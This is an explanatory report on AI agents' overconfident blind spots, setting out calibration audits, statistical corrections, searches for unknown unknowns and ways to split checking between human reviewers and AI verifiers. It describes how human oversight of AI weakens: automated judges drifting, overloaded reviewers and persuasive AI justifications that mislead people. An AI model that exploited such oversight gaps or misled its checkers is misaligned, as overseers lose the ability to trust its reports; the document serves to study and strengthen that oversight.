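If an agent gains n blind spots each year and people fix a fraction c of the existing ones, the total settles at n / c, the level at which people fix as many as the agent gains. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of task and has a blind spot in 20 of them (the numbers are invented). Each year people fix half of the blind spots, and the agent takes on 50 new kinds of task, 10 of them with a blind spot. After four years only about one of the original 20 is left, but the agent still has 20 blind spots, now in 7% of its 300 kinds of task instead of 20%.

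Tracking only the original 20 blind spots would make the problem look nearly solved, even though the total had not fallen from year to year. That total would climb towards 40 if people fixed only a quarter of the blind spots each year, and it would fall towards zero if agents stopped taking on new kinds of work.

The disagreement is therefore about how quickly people and developers fix blind spots (c) compared with how quickly new work creates them (n), and none of these studies measures either rate. The benchmark results are evidence about c, but only for gaps that developers knew about and could score. They probably overstate c, since a blind spot that nobody has noticed can't have a benchmark. But n may be lower than pessimists expect if skill and good calibration carry over to new work, as they partly did in the training experiments.

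## How to find blind spots by experiment

To find out where its agent is overconfident, a team has to sample tasks from its own work, compare the agent's confidence with people's verdicts, and then vary what the agent is given to find out why it went wrong. Published benchmarks aren't enough because they tend to leave out the work where blind spots are most likely.

### Why benchmarks miss this work

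Benchmark builders usually want a program to do the grading, so that thousands of runs cost little. Benchmarks therefore tend to leave out tasks that a person can judge at a glance but a program can't judge at all. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this to looking for lost keys under the streetlight, where the light is good, instead of where they fell.

*Benchmarking Real Work*, the first of two posts from May 2026, makes the argument about HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR uses to estimate the length of tasks agents can complete. The post adds that models do best when they can measure their own progress, for instance by running tests until they all pass. These tasks are also the easiest to grade, so benchmarks contain too many of the tasks that suit agents. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easily graded tasks and 40% of the rest, and real work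 is an even mixture of the two. Its success rate on real work is 65%, but a benchmark in which 95% of the tasks are easy to grade would give 87.5%.

Choosing longer tasks does not remove the bias. The second post, *tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, argues that a vague two-hour task is probably harder for an agent than a precise one, and that benchmarks mostly contain precise tasks at every length. It recommends recording several properties of each task, such as its labour cost and how much information a person had to give the agent. The kinds of task to investigate are those whose results these properties fail to predict.

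The posts offer little data on this beyond the observation that models seem to do worse on tasks graded by hand. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, is consistent with that observation. An agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation, and can run the original any number of times to compare outputs. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski said that agents had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. His colleague Greg Burnham defended benchmarks by arguing that models that do well on one set of questions also do well on similar ones. That is a good reason to trust a score for work that resembles the benchmark, but not for work the benchmark leaves out.

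### An audit by domain

A team can look for blind spots in its own agent as follows:

1. List the kinds of work the organisation does, and draw tasks at random from each. Include work that people have stopped giving the agent, since they may have stopped because it kept failing.
2. Write down what counts as success. When the agent finishes, and before anyone else looks, ask it for the chance that its work meets that definition.
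3. Ask people to judge the work without seeing the agent's confidence or explanation. Mix in some work by colleagues, so that the judges don't know who made what, and time each verdict from opening the file to deciding.
4. In each domain, subtract the success rate from the average confidence, and calculate an interval around the result.
5. Find out whether failures in that domain ever reach the agent or its developer. If they do, the agent may be overconfident there, but the domain is not a blind spot.
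6. Compare the cost of a reliable verdict from a person with the cost of one from the agent.

The agent and the person have to use the same definition in step 2. If the agent estimates the chance that a page passes its tests, and the person decides whether a client would accept it, the difference between their answers doesn't measure overconfidence.

Tasks that take days are hard to sample because someone unfamiliar with the work needs a long time to judge the result. *Benchmarking Real Work* proposes collecting them from engineers' ordinary work. Before starting a task, an engineer saves the state of the project and a rough note of what she plans to do. After she finishes, an AI model turns the note into a full specification and drafts the grading criteria, which she checks. An agent then attempts the task from the saved starting point. Since she has just done the same work, grading the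 attempt should take her less than 5% of the time the task took, according to the post.

Step 6 needs a second, more careful set of verdicts, because treating a person's quick look as the truth would unfairly count the person as always right when compared with the agent. The team could have experts slowly review 20 items in each domain, then use their verdicts to count the false passes and false alarms of both the quick look and the agent. With 20 domains and ten minutes per review, this would take about 67 hours.

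### How many checks it takes

To estimate a success rate p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, a team needs about

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²**

checked items. The number is largest when p is 50%, so a team that doesn't know p can plan for that. A margin of 10 points then takes 96 items. Twenty domains need 1,920 checks, or 32 hours at one minute each.

The total depends heavily on the type of work. If each check took 11.4 minutes, the time people needed to judge a freelance project, the same audit would take about 365 hours. Halving the margin of error to 5 points would quadruple the number of checks.

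The interval for overconfidence comes from the individual tasks. For each one, subtract the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the stated confidence. If the average of these differences is d and their standard deviation is s, the 95% interval is

**d ± 1.96 × s / √n**

Suppose an agent states 80% confidence on all 96 tasks in a domain and succeeds on 58 of them. It is about 20 points too confident, and the interval runs from roughly 10 to 29 points. The team can be fairly sure that the agent is overconfident, but can't tell whether the overconfidence is mild or severe.

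Working in two stages can save time. The team first checks 24 items in each of 20 domains, which takes eight hours and gives a margin of about 20 points, enough for a first look. If the agent looks at least 20 points overconfident in five domains, the team can check 96 new items in each, which takes another eight hours and brings the total to half that of the full audit. But a domain where the agent really is 20 points too confident has only an even chance of reaching the second stage.

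These figures also assume that the tasks are independent. If the 96 tasks come from 12 projects of eight tasks each, one misunderstanding can affect all eight tasks in a project. When m tasks share a project and their outcomes have correlation ρ, a sample of n tasks is equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tasks. With a correlation of 0.2, the 96 tasks are equivalent to only 40, and the margin grows to about 15 points. Taking one task from each of 96 projects avoids the problem.

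### Correcting for many domains

If a team tests 20 domains at the 5% significance level and the agent is perfectly calibrated in all of them, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each domain is tested at 0.25%.

The correction makes real problems easier to miss. With 96 items per domain, a single uncorrected test has an 80% chance of detecting an agent that is about 14 points too confident. With the correction, the agent has to be about 20 points too confident for the same chance of detection.

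The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the share of findings that are false, averaged over many audits, instead of trying to prevent any false finding. The team calculates a p-value for each domain, which is the chance of seeing at least this much overconfidence if the agent were well calibrated. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a cut-off of k × q / m, where m is the number of domains and q is the share of false findings it will accept. It flags every domain up to the last one whose p-value falls below its cut-off.

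With 20 domains and q at 10%, the first five cut-offs are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. If the smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.060, and the rest are above 0.1, the team flags four domains. The Bonferroni correction would have flagged one. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team that will recheck flagged domains anyway, since a false finding then adds only a few hours of work.

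A team that chooses its groups after seeing the results needs a fresh sample. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) searched half of their questions for properties associated with a higher error rate, then confirmed the patterns in the other half. In a test they had designed to contain a pattern, the model's error rate was 65% on questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the others, and the method found this difference easily.

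On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, the method confirmed no blind spots. In simulations with 150 questions, it confirmed a real 10-point difference less than 4% of the time, and the difference had to be about 36 points for the method to find it 80% of the time. A small audit that finds no blind spots is therefore weak evidence that there are none. The method, which sets its threshold by shuffling the labels, produced more false reports than the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so a team can use the standard correction without disadvantage.

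### Confidence that is right within groups

An agent can be right on average in every domain and still be overconfident about some of the work. Suppose it states 80% confidence on everything, and its success rates are as follows, with equal numbers of tasks in each combination:

| | English | German | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Slides | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

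The agent is 10 points too confident about German web pages and English slides, but auditing by type of work alone or by language alone shows no problem.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, gave a formal version of the demand that confidence be right within groups. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is calibrated in every one of them, including groups that overlap. For every group S and every stated confidence v, it must satisfy

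**|v − average chance of success among tasks in S with confidence v| ≤ α**

where α is a small tolerance. The agent in the table fails if the collection includes German web pages.

The idea comes from work on preventing discrimination, for example in lending. A bank could predict the same low chance of repayment for everyone in a poor neighbourhood. The prediction would be right on average, but it would harm the residents who were likely to repay. Similarly, if an agent states the same confidence on every page layout, adding groups such as "layouts with long German words" forces it to distinguish between layouts.

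The collection can't include every possible group, because after any audit someone could put all the failures into one group with a success rate of zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require groups that are large enough and that a program of limited complexity can identify from the data available before the outcome. The number of examples needed to learn a multicalibrated predictor grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but rises steeply as the groups get smaller or the tolerance gets tighter. The researchers also prove that such a predictor need not be less accurate than the one it replaces.

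Multicalibration applies only to groups that a program can recognise, so it can miss errors involving unwritten standards. For example, nothing in the files identifies reports to clients who received a promise by phone. An agent could be multicalibrated for every group identifiable from its files and still be badly overconfident about those reports.

### Finding the cause

Once an audit has found a domain where the agent is overconfident, the team can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. As in the phone-screen tests, each experiment needs to include both good and faulty work.

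| What the team does | Faulty work | Good work | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants a fault that is plain in the agent's evidence | Agent misses it | Agent passes it | Perception limit |
| Adds the missing evidence | Agent now catches the fault | Agent still passes it | Access limit |
| Adds the missing rule | Agent now catches the fault | Agent still passes it | Unwritten standard |
| Adds either one | Agent rejects more | Agent also rejects more | None shown: the agent has become stricter |

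Sun and colleagues planted faults in copies of phone screens and discarded any copy where the change wasn't visible on the first screen. This step is essential, because missing a fault that the screenshot doesn't show would be evidence of an access limit rather than a blind spot. They also needed clean pages, and accepted a generated page only if two AI judges found that it met every item of its specification. About a fifth failed.

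A team should also measure noticing a flaw separately from repairing it. In the chart tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini repaired 40% of the charts that were the wrong type when it wasn't told the flaw, and only 53% when it was. Most of its failures on those charts therefore had little to do with noticing the flaw.

A team can test for a blind spot by giving the agent more evidence. Suppose an agent approves 100 valves from photos, though 50 of them leak. The team gives it the flow readings for all 100 and asks again. If it now rejects most of the leaking valves and still approves the sound ones, the readings contained information it couldn't get from the photos.

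If the raw log doesn't change the agent's verdict, the agent may not have understood the readings. The team can then replace the log with one sentence, such as "Water flowed for six minutes after the valve was closed." If that changes the verdict, the cause is a perception limit.

Removing evidence can show what an agent relies on. In the chart tests, Gemma repaired far fewer charts without the written summary, but withholding the data table lowered its repair rate by only one percentage point. Giving an agent more tables might therefore have done little to improve its verdicts on those charts, even though the tables contained the correct values.

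**Adding the standard.** For the lift company's reports, the team would write down everything Marta and her colleagues know about the clients and give the agent the same list for every report. Giving the agent only the rule that a report breaks would give away the answer.

It should also try a list of equally specific rules that have nothing to do with the faults. Suppose the agent reviews 50 reports that break one of Marta's rules and 50 that don't (the numbers are invented):

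| Given to the agent | Faulty reports caught | Good reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 10 | 5 |
| Files and unrelated rules | 22 | 17 |
| Files and Marta's rules | 41 | 6 |

The unrelated rules made the agent flag more of everything, so its 12 extra catches came with 12 extra false alarms. With Marta's rules, it made 31 more catches and raised one more false alarm, which is the result to expect if the agent had been missing an unwritten standard.

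Sometimes the agent still misses the faults when it has both the evidence and the rules. It may lack the skill to apply them, or it may need several missing facts at once. The people who set the standard may also disagree with each other, and asking two of them to judge the same work separately is a quick way to check for this.

### Searching where nobody thought to look

An audit by domain covers only the domains on the list. Planting faults has the same weakness. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) points out that a team has to know which faults to plant. Random sampling could in principle find the blind spots that both methods miss, but it is very slow when failures are rare.

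*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a model that flags hate speech on web pages. If one page in a thousand contains hate speech and the model misses 5% of those, someone has to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. Inspecting the pages where the model has the lowest confidence turns up more errors, but not the dangerous "unknown unknowns", which the model gets wrong with high confidence.

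One experiment paid people to find a model's blind spots. The first design paid up to 50 cents for each page that the model misclassified, but participants had to wait for a human judge and couldn't tell how well they were doing. The second design showed them the model's classification immediately. Participants then collected harmless pages that the model had flagged, which were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the model was wrong. The final design had a separate task for each type of error and paid more for errors the model had made with higher confidence.

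With that design, the model had misclassified 27% of the pages that players submitted as missed hate speech, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly across its confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that players found, the model had been completely confident. Finding a page takes longer than judging one, so the gain per hour of labour was probably smaller than the gain per page.

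A company could run the same contest among its staff by paying them to find tasks on which the agent is at least 90% confident and a colleague confirms that it failed. This suits work that people can check in seconds. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a way to guide the players by summarising the model's confident predictions as simple rules and challenging people to find exceptions. For a web agent, the rule might be "it is confident whenever the page loads and the tests pass", and a player would look for an unusable page that loads and passes the tests.

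Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of what to check. Their method works with a fixed number of human verdicts:

1. Group the confident predictions so that each group contains similar inputs with similar confidence.
2. Ask a person to check one prediction from each group.
3. Score each group by the errors found there so far, plus a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks.
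4. Check another prediction from the group with the highest score, update the scores and repeat until the checks run out.

In one test, a model confidently labelled white dogs as cats because it had been trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The method soon learned to check the groups of white and brown dogs often and the group of white cats rarely.

This method assumes that errors occur in clusters and that the available data contain features that distinguish those clusters. Without such features, Lakkaraju and colleagues say, no method can do better than searching blindly. The second assumption is reasonable for badly wrapped headings but fails for a promise made by phone, so a contest among experienced staff works better for unwritten standards.

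Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found another problem with this kind of search. Once it finds a group with many errors, it tends to keep returning errors from that group. On a set of cat and dog photos, most of the first five errors it would return were tabby cats near a cage. Bansal and Weld reduced the reward for errors that resemble earlier ones, and their search covered the different kinds of error better on four data sets.

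Later methods need fewer labels or no predefined groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of online comments whose toxicity a language model misjudged. They identified several groups well after asking people to label the group membership of only 2% to 10% of the comments. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated search that generates new questions from existing benchmarks and sorts the failures into clusters. Because the search starts from benchmarks, it is less likely to reach the kinds of work they leave out.

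In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) searched directly for differences between a model's confidence and its success. They trained a small network to place questions close together if the model's confidence was wrong in the same direction, then averaged the confidence errors in each neighbourhood. This revealed regions of overconfidence and underconfidence that had partly cancelled out in the overall figures.

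The tests covered 12 language models and four sets of questions, which made 48 combinations. In 18 of them, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region contained 41% of the questions on average. In several families of models, the larger models were more uneven than the smaller ones, so a better model may need this kind of audit more. But the tests used only questions with recorded answers, and models without the later training that turns them into assistants or agents.

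A search for failures can show where agents go wrong, but it can't measure how often. If staff submit 30 agent-written invitations that went wrong, for example, the team should add invitations to its list of domains and check a fresh random sample to estimate the failure rate.

### What can spoil the results

People miss faults too, and this hides overconfidence. Let p be the true success rate, a the chance that a person passes faulty work, and r the chance that a person rejects good work. Then:

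**Measured success rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a**

Suppose an agent states 80% confidence and succeeds half the time, and the people checking its work accept 30% of the bad work and reject 3% of the good work. They will measure a success rate of about 63.5%, so the agent will seem 16.5 points overconfident when it is actually 30 points overconfident. Checking more items will narrow the confidence interval, but it will still be centered near 63.5% instead of 50%.

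The team can correct for this if it knows how reliable its checkers are. Rearranging the formula gives p = (measured rate − a) / (1 − a − r), which is 50% in the example. To estimate a and r, the team can give the checkers some work with planted faults and some known to be good, without telling them. The correction doesn't help when two people want different things from the same document, so in that case it is more honest to report each person's success rate separately.

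A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one because it is the only flaw in the work, or harder because it is subtler than any real mistake. Sun and colleagues compared how 21 models and variants ranked on planted faults with how they ranked on real Android screens. The rank correlation was 0.91 for false alarms on clean screens but only 0.58 for F1, which combines missed faults and false alarms. The planted faults therefore predicted well which models raise few false alarms on clean screens, but predicted less well which models are best overall.

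*CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults planted in recordings of agents at work, sets out several precautions. Each fault should correspond to a documented failure, people should confirm a sample of the faults, and the altered recordings should otherwise resemble clean ones. A simple program that looks for traces of editing should be unable to tell the two apart. This last test matters because, in one part of the benchmark, every clean recording followed a fixed rule and every planted fault broke it. Checking for the broken rule found all 188 faults with no false alarms, which is little evidence of an ability to find faults in ordinary work. The simplest precaution is to reuse natural faults from the audit, once people have confirmed them.

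An automated verifier can become unreliable when the agent changes, as the judge of freelance projects did when newer models arrived. A team that uses one should have people check a random sample of its approvals each time the model changes, and keep that sample out of any further tuning.

The sample can be small. If people check 60 approvals and find no errors, the team can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the verifier's approvals are wrong, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked. If half the approvals were wrong, as they were for the freelance projects, the first 20 checks would almost certainly reveal the problem, and would take 20 minutes at one minute each.

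## How to divide checking between people and AI

Once an audit has measured how often an agent fails at each kind of work, a team can decide which work a person should check. The decision depends on that failure rate, which mistakes the AI check already catches, and how serious a mistake would be.

### When a person's check is worth its cost

A person's check prevents a loss only when the work is wrong, the AI check has missed the fault and the person catches it. A team should therefore ask a person when

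**chance the work is wrong × share of errors the AI check misses × share of those the person catches × loss > cost of the person's check**

Suppose an audit finds that 60% of an agent's web pages are faulty. The AI check misses 60% of the faulty pages, and a person catches 90% of those. Each faulty page loses $5, and a one-minute check by a person costs $1. The person's check is worth making because it saves an average of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 × $5 = $1.62 per page, which is more than it costs.

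If the team instead uses the agent's own estimate of its error rate, 20%, the benefit falls to $0.54 and the team skips the check. Over 100 pages, 36 faults then get through and cost $180. Checking every page would cost $100 and let through about four faults, for a total cost of $118.

With these figures, a person should check any kind of work with an error rate above 37%. The agent's estimate falls below that threshold because the agent is overconfident about web pages. In a blind spot the agent's confidence is always too high, so routing work by confidence fails where people are most needed. Routing by the measured error rate avoids this, because the rate comes from people's verdicts. A rough measurement is enough. An audit of 96 pages would put the error rate between about 50% and 70%, both above the threshold, and the benefit between $1.35 and $1.89.

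The agent's confidence can still help people decide what to check within a domain. If the agent fails on 20% of the pages it is most confident about and 80% of the others, people can skip checking the first group. But the team has to measure those two failure rates as well.

The rule doesn't account for good pages that a person wrongly rejects, which make the check less worthwhile. The verdict is also useful as feedback, and counting that would make the check more worthwhile.

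*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version for cases where no AI checks the agent's work and the human reviewer is always right. The agent should hand over a decision when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error). If a review costs $1 and an error costs $5, that threshold is 80%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises the more the agent overestimates or underestimates its own accuracy.

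The researchers then tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments, and inferred each model's confidence from how readily it handed decisions over. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of comment.

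The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to reason through the downsides of each option before deciding. When they gave it a measured accuracy for each type of case, it made the right choice nearly every time. Without that figure, it made one up and was right about 84% of the time. So a model can apply the rule easily, but someone has to supply the measured accuracy.

### What deferral methods assume about feedback

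Two areas of machine learning research study when a model should hand over a decision. In one, selective prediction, a model answers some questions and abstains on the rest. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper in which Chow weighed the harm of an error against the harm of declining to answer. The usual measures are coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. A stricter cut-off for answering normally lowers both.

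A team needs graded answers to choose the cut-off. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that calculates an upper limit on the error rate at each possible cut-off, then picks the most permissive cut-off whose limit is within the target. Suppose the target is 5%. If a cut-off accepts 200 graded answers and 10 are wrong, its measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be about 8%, so the method would choose a stricter cut-off. The guarantee covers only work like the graded sample, so it doesn't cover page layouts if nobody has graded any.

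Where graded work is plentiful, selective prediction can be useful. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), dropping the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest by 4.8 points on average and helped in all 36 combinations tested. The least confident fifth of the attempts contained half of the errors, and the other half were among attempts that a team would have been more inclined to trust.

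Learning to defer also models the person. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a system that either predicts or passes the case to an expert, depending on which is likely to do better. The system can keep a hard case if the expert is even worse at it. They point out that the expert may have information the model lacks, for instance because of privacy rules, so the model has to learn when to defer without it. Training requires past cases with both the right answer and the expert's decision.

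A system in daily use seldom has such a complete record. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the answer to an expert. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may start accepting every answer at that level. It then receives no more verdicts on those answers, so it never corrects its early estimate, even if that estimate was too high.

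Their remedy is for the system to calculate the lowest plausible accuracy for each confidence level and treat it as the true accuracy. In a run of 1,000 tasks, five right answers in a row give a lower limit of 17%, and 50 in a row give 84%. If a review costs $1, an error costs $5 and there is no queue, the system would keep consulting the expert until about 40 answers in a row were right.

The method also counts the delay each new case causes for the cases behind it, so it sends the expert fewer cases when there is a backlog. It assumes that the expert is always right and that the model's accuracy never changes, so a company would need new verdicts each time it updates its agent.

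### Do people and AI judge better together?

If people and AI make different mistakes, their combined verdicts should be more accurate than either's alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it has been hard to achieve.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

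Adding AI helped where people were better alone (0.46), and adding people hurt where AI was better alone (−0.54). One experiment used the same design for several tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

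In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people and AI together again did better than people alone (0.53). In the minority of experiments that also tested AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison does not show that dividing the task caused the better results.

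Three experiments tested dividing the work by using the AI's confidence to choose between its answer and people's. The figures for people are based on majority votes.

| Experiment | AI alone | People alone | Routed by confidence | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, 2025 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | – |
| Mixed questions, May 2026 | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| AI safety judgements, October 2026 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 0.3 points below the better of the two, on average | 78.0% |

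In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking study from Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI and paid online raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI researched each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time, so giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used for the final score, which slightly inflates the result.

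*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found almost no gain from routing questions between people and AI. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, and only 8.9% of all questions were ones that people got right and the model got wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more room for improvement. People were right and Claude Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 items, so perfect routing would reach 78% accuracy. But none of the tested methods could reliably identify those items. Routing lost an average of 0.3 points across 260 combinations of data, model and method, even after picking the best routing policy for each using the test results.

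These experiments are weak evidence about checking for a stuck valve or an ugly page. The participants were online workers answering questions on a screen, and they rarely had evidence that the AI lacked, whereas a tenant beside a washing machine does. In the pooled experiments, combining people and AI helped when people alone outperformed the AI, which gives some reason to expect a tenant's check to be more useful than these raters' answers.

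### Four ways to share the work

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 pages with the error rate, loss and costs from the first example. The AI check costs five cents a page and also flags 10% of the good pages. The table compares four arrangements, with two versions of the second, and ignores the cost of reworking good pages. All the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | People's time | AI's cost | Faults that get through | Total |
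|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | $1,000 | $0 | 60 | $1,300 |
| AI filters, people check what it flags | $280 | $50 | 384 | $2,250 |
| AI filters, people check what it passes | $720 | $50 | 36 | $950 |
| AI gathers evidence, a person decides | $333 | $100 | 60 | $733 |
| People write the standard, AI applies it | $600 once | $50 | 90 | $1,100, then $500 |

When people check everything, a person accepts each page or sends it back. The result doesn't depend on the AI's judgement, and every verdict is feedback on the agent. This suits new kinds of work, where nobody yet knows the error rate, but every added page takes more of people's time.

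With an AI filter, the AI checks every page first, and people then check either the pages it flagged or the pages it passed. Here it is better to return the flagged pages to the agent and have people check the ones that passed. Many teams would naturally have people check the flagged pages instead, which is the worst choice in the table because 360 faulty pages passed the filter. If only 50 of the 1,000 pages were faulty and the AI caught 95% of them, checking the flagged pages would be better, costing about $229 in total compared with about $909 for checking the rest. A verifier that abstains adds a third pile of undecided cases, which people should usually check.

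In the third arrangement, the AI collects what the person needs to check the work, and the person decides whether it passes. For a web page, the AI could open the page on three screen sizes, complete an order and put the screenshots side by side. The table is based on the assumption that this cuts the person's time from a minute to 20 seconds without affecting what they catch. If the screenshots left out so much that the person caught less than about 71% of the faults, it would be cheaper to have people check everything themselves.

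How well people check depends heavily on what the AI shows them. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of help on the sentences their AI was unsure about. Showing the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or confidence led people to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. With this help and a majority vote, the combined system's overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

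Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. On the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. On one set of questions about lying, when the AI's top choice was wrong but one of the other two answers was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. They weren't told which answer was the AI's top choice, so a persuasive justification may be enough to mislead people.

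The benefit of help can also fade. In a later round of the fact-checking study, raters from the same pool had become better at working alone, and the quotations no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

In the last arrangement, experts spend their time writing a standard for what makes a page acceptable. The figures in the table are based on ten hours of this work and an AI check that then misses 15% of the faulty pages instead of 60%. This arrangement costs more than the third for the first 1,000 pages and less after that.

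Microsoft recommends recording who performs each check, what it takes to set up, what it proves and what result it leaves. Writing this down often reveals that a familiar check proves very little. For documentation of old software, a program can confirm that every item mentioned exists in the code, and an AI can check that the document follows the agreed format. A domain expert then marks each business rule in one module as confirmed or corrected. This division fails when nobody can state the standard or when the facts change, so experts still have to review a sample and update the rules.

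### What happens when reviewers cannot keep up

The 90% catch rate in these examples assumes an attentive reviewer. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 30% of what the AI check missed, the benefit of the $1 check falls from $1.62 to $0.54, and skipping it would be the right decision. The agent's overconfident estimate also put the benefit at $0.54, but in that case skipping the check would have been a mistake.

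*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code). By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
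|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing in total. As the number of pull requests tripled, the number with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment.

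The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that many of the lost reviews had not been worth the time they took. But these measures can miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain, so He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse.

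In open-source AI projects, human review is rarer where contributors automate more of their work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but below 30% of those from "fleet operators", the most heavily automated contributors. People reviewed only about 50% of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so automation does not explain the whole gap.

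Adding AI reviewers may not reduce the load on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no sign that those who used AI for reviewing had less trouble with review volume. Its interviews suggest that people turn to AI reviewers because they are already overloaded, so the survey comparison could hide a real benefit.

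Apart from being overloaded, people who check an AI's work may defer to it too readily. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, depending on their experience. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately flawed one. Improving the AI check can therefore lower the share of its errors that people catch.

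Polished work seems to have a similar effect. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or a working program, with other conversations. When there was an artifact, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that these users had also put more effort into explaining what they wanted, and warns that the data are only correlational. Some users may have tested the result outside the conversation.

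A quick look can seem sufficient when the parts a person sees are fine, as with the COBOL documentation. A team can plant faults to measure how many a quick look catches. It can also ask reviewers a question they can't answer without looking, such as "Which button completes the order on a phone?" Shi and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, but did not test this.

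### Is human checking becoming the scarce resource?

In the economic model of Catalini and colleagues, AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, but checking it takes human time and experience, which grow slowly. The amount of work people can afford to verify then limits the economy. Experts check faster than novices, but if their wages rise faster than their speed, each check becomes more expensive. Companies respond by checking samples and reserving experts for work where a failure would be expensive.

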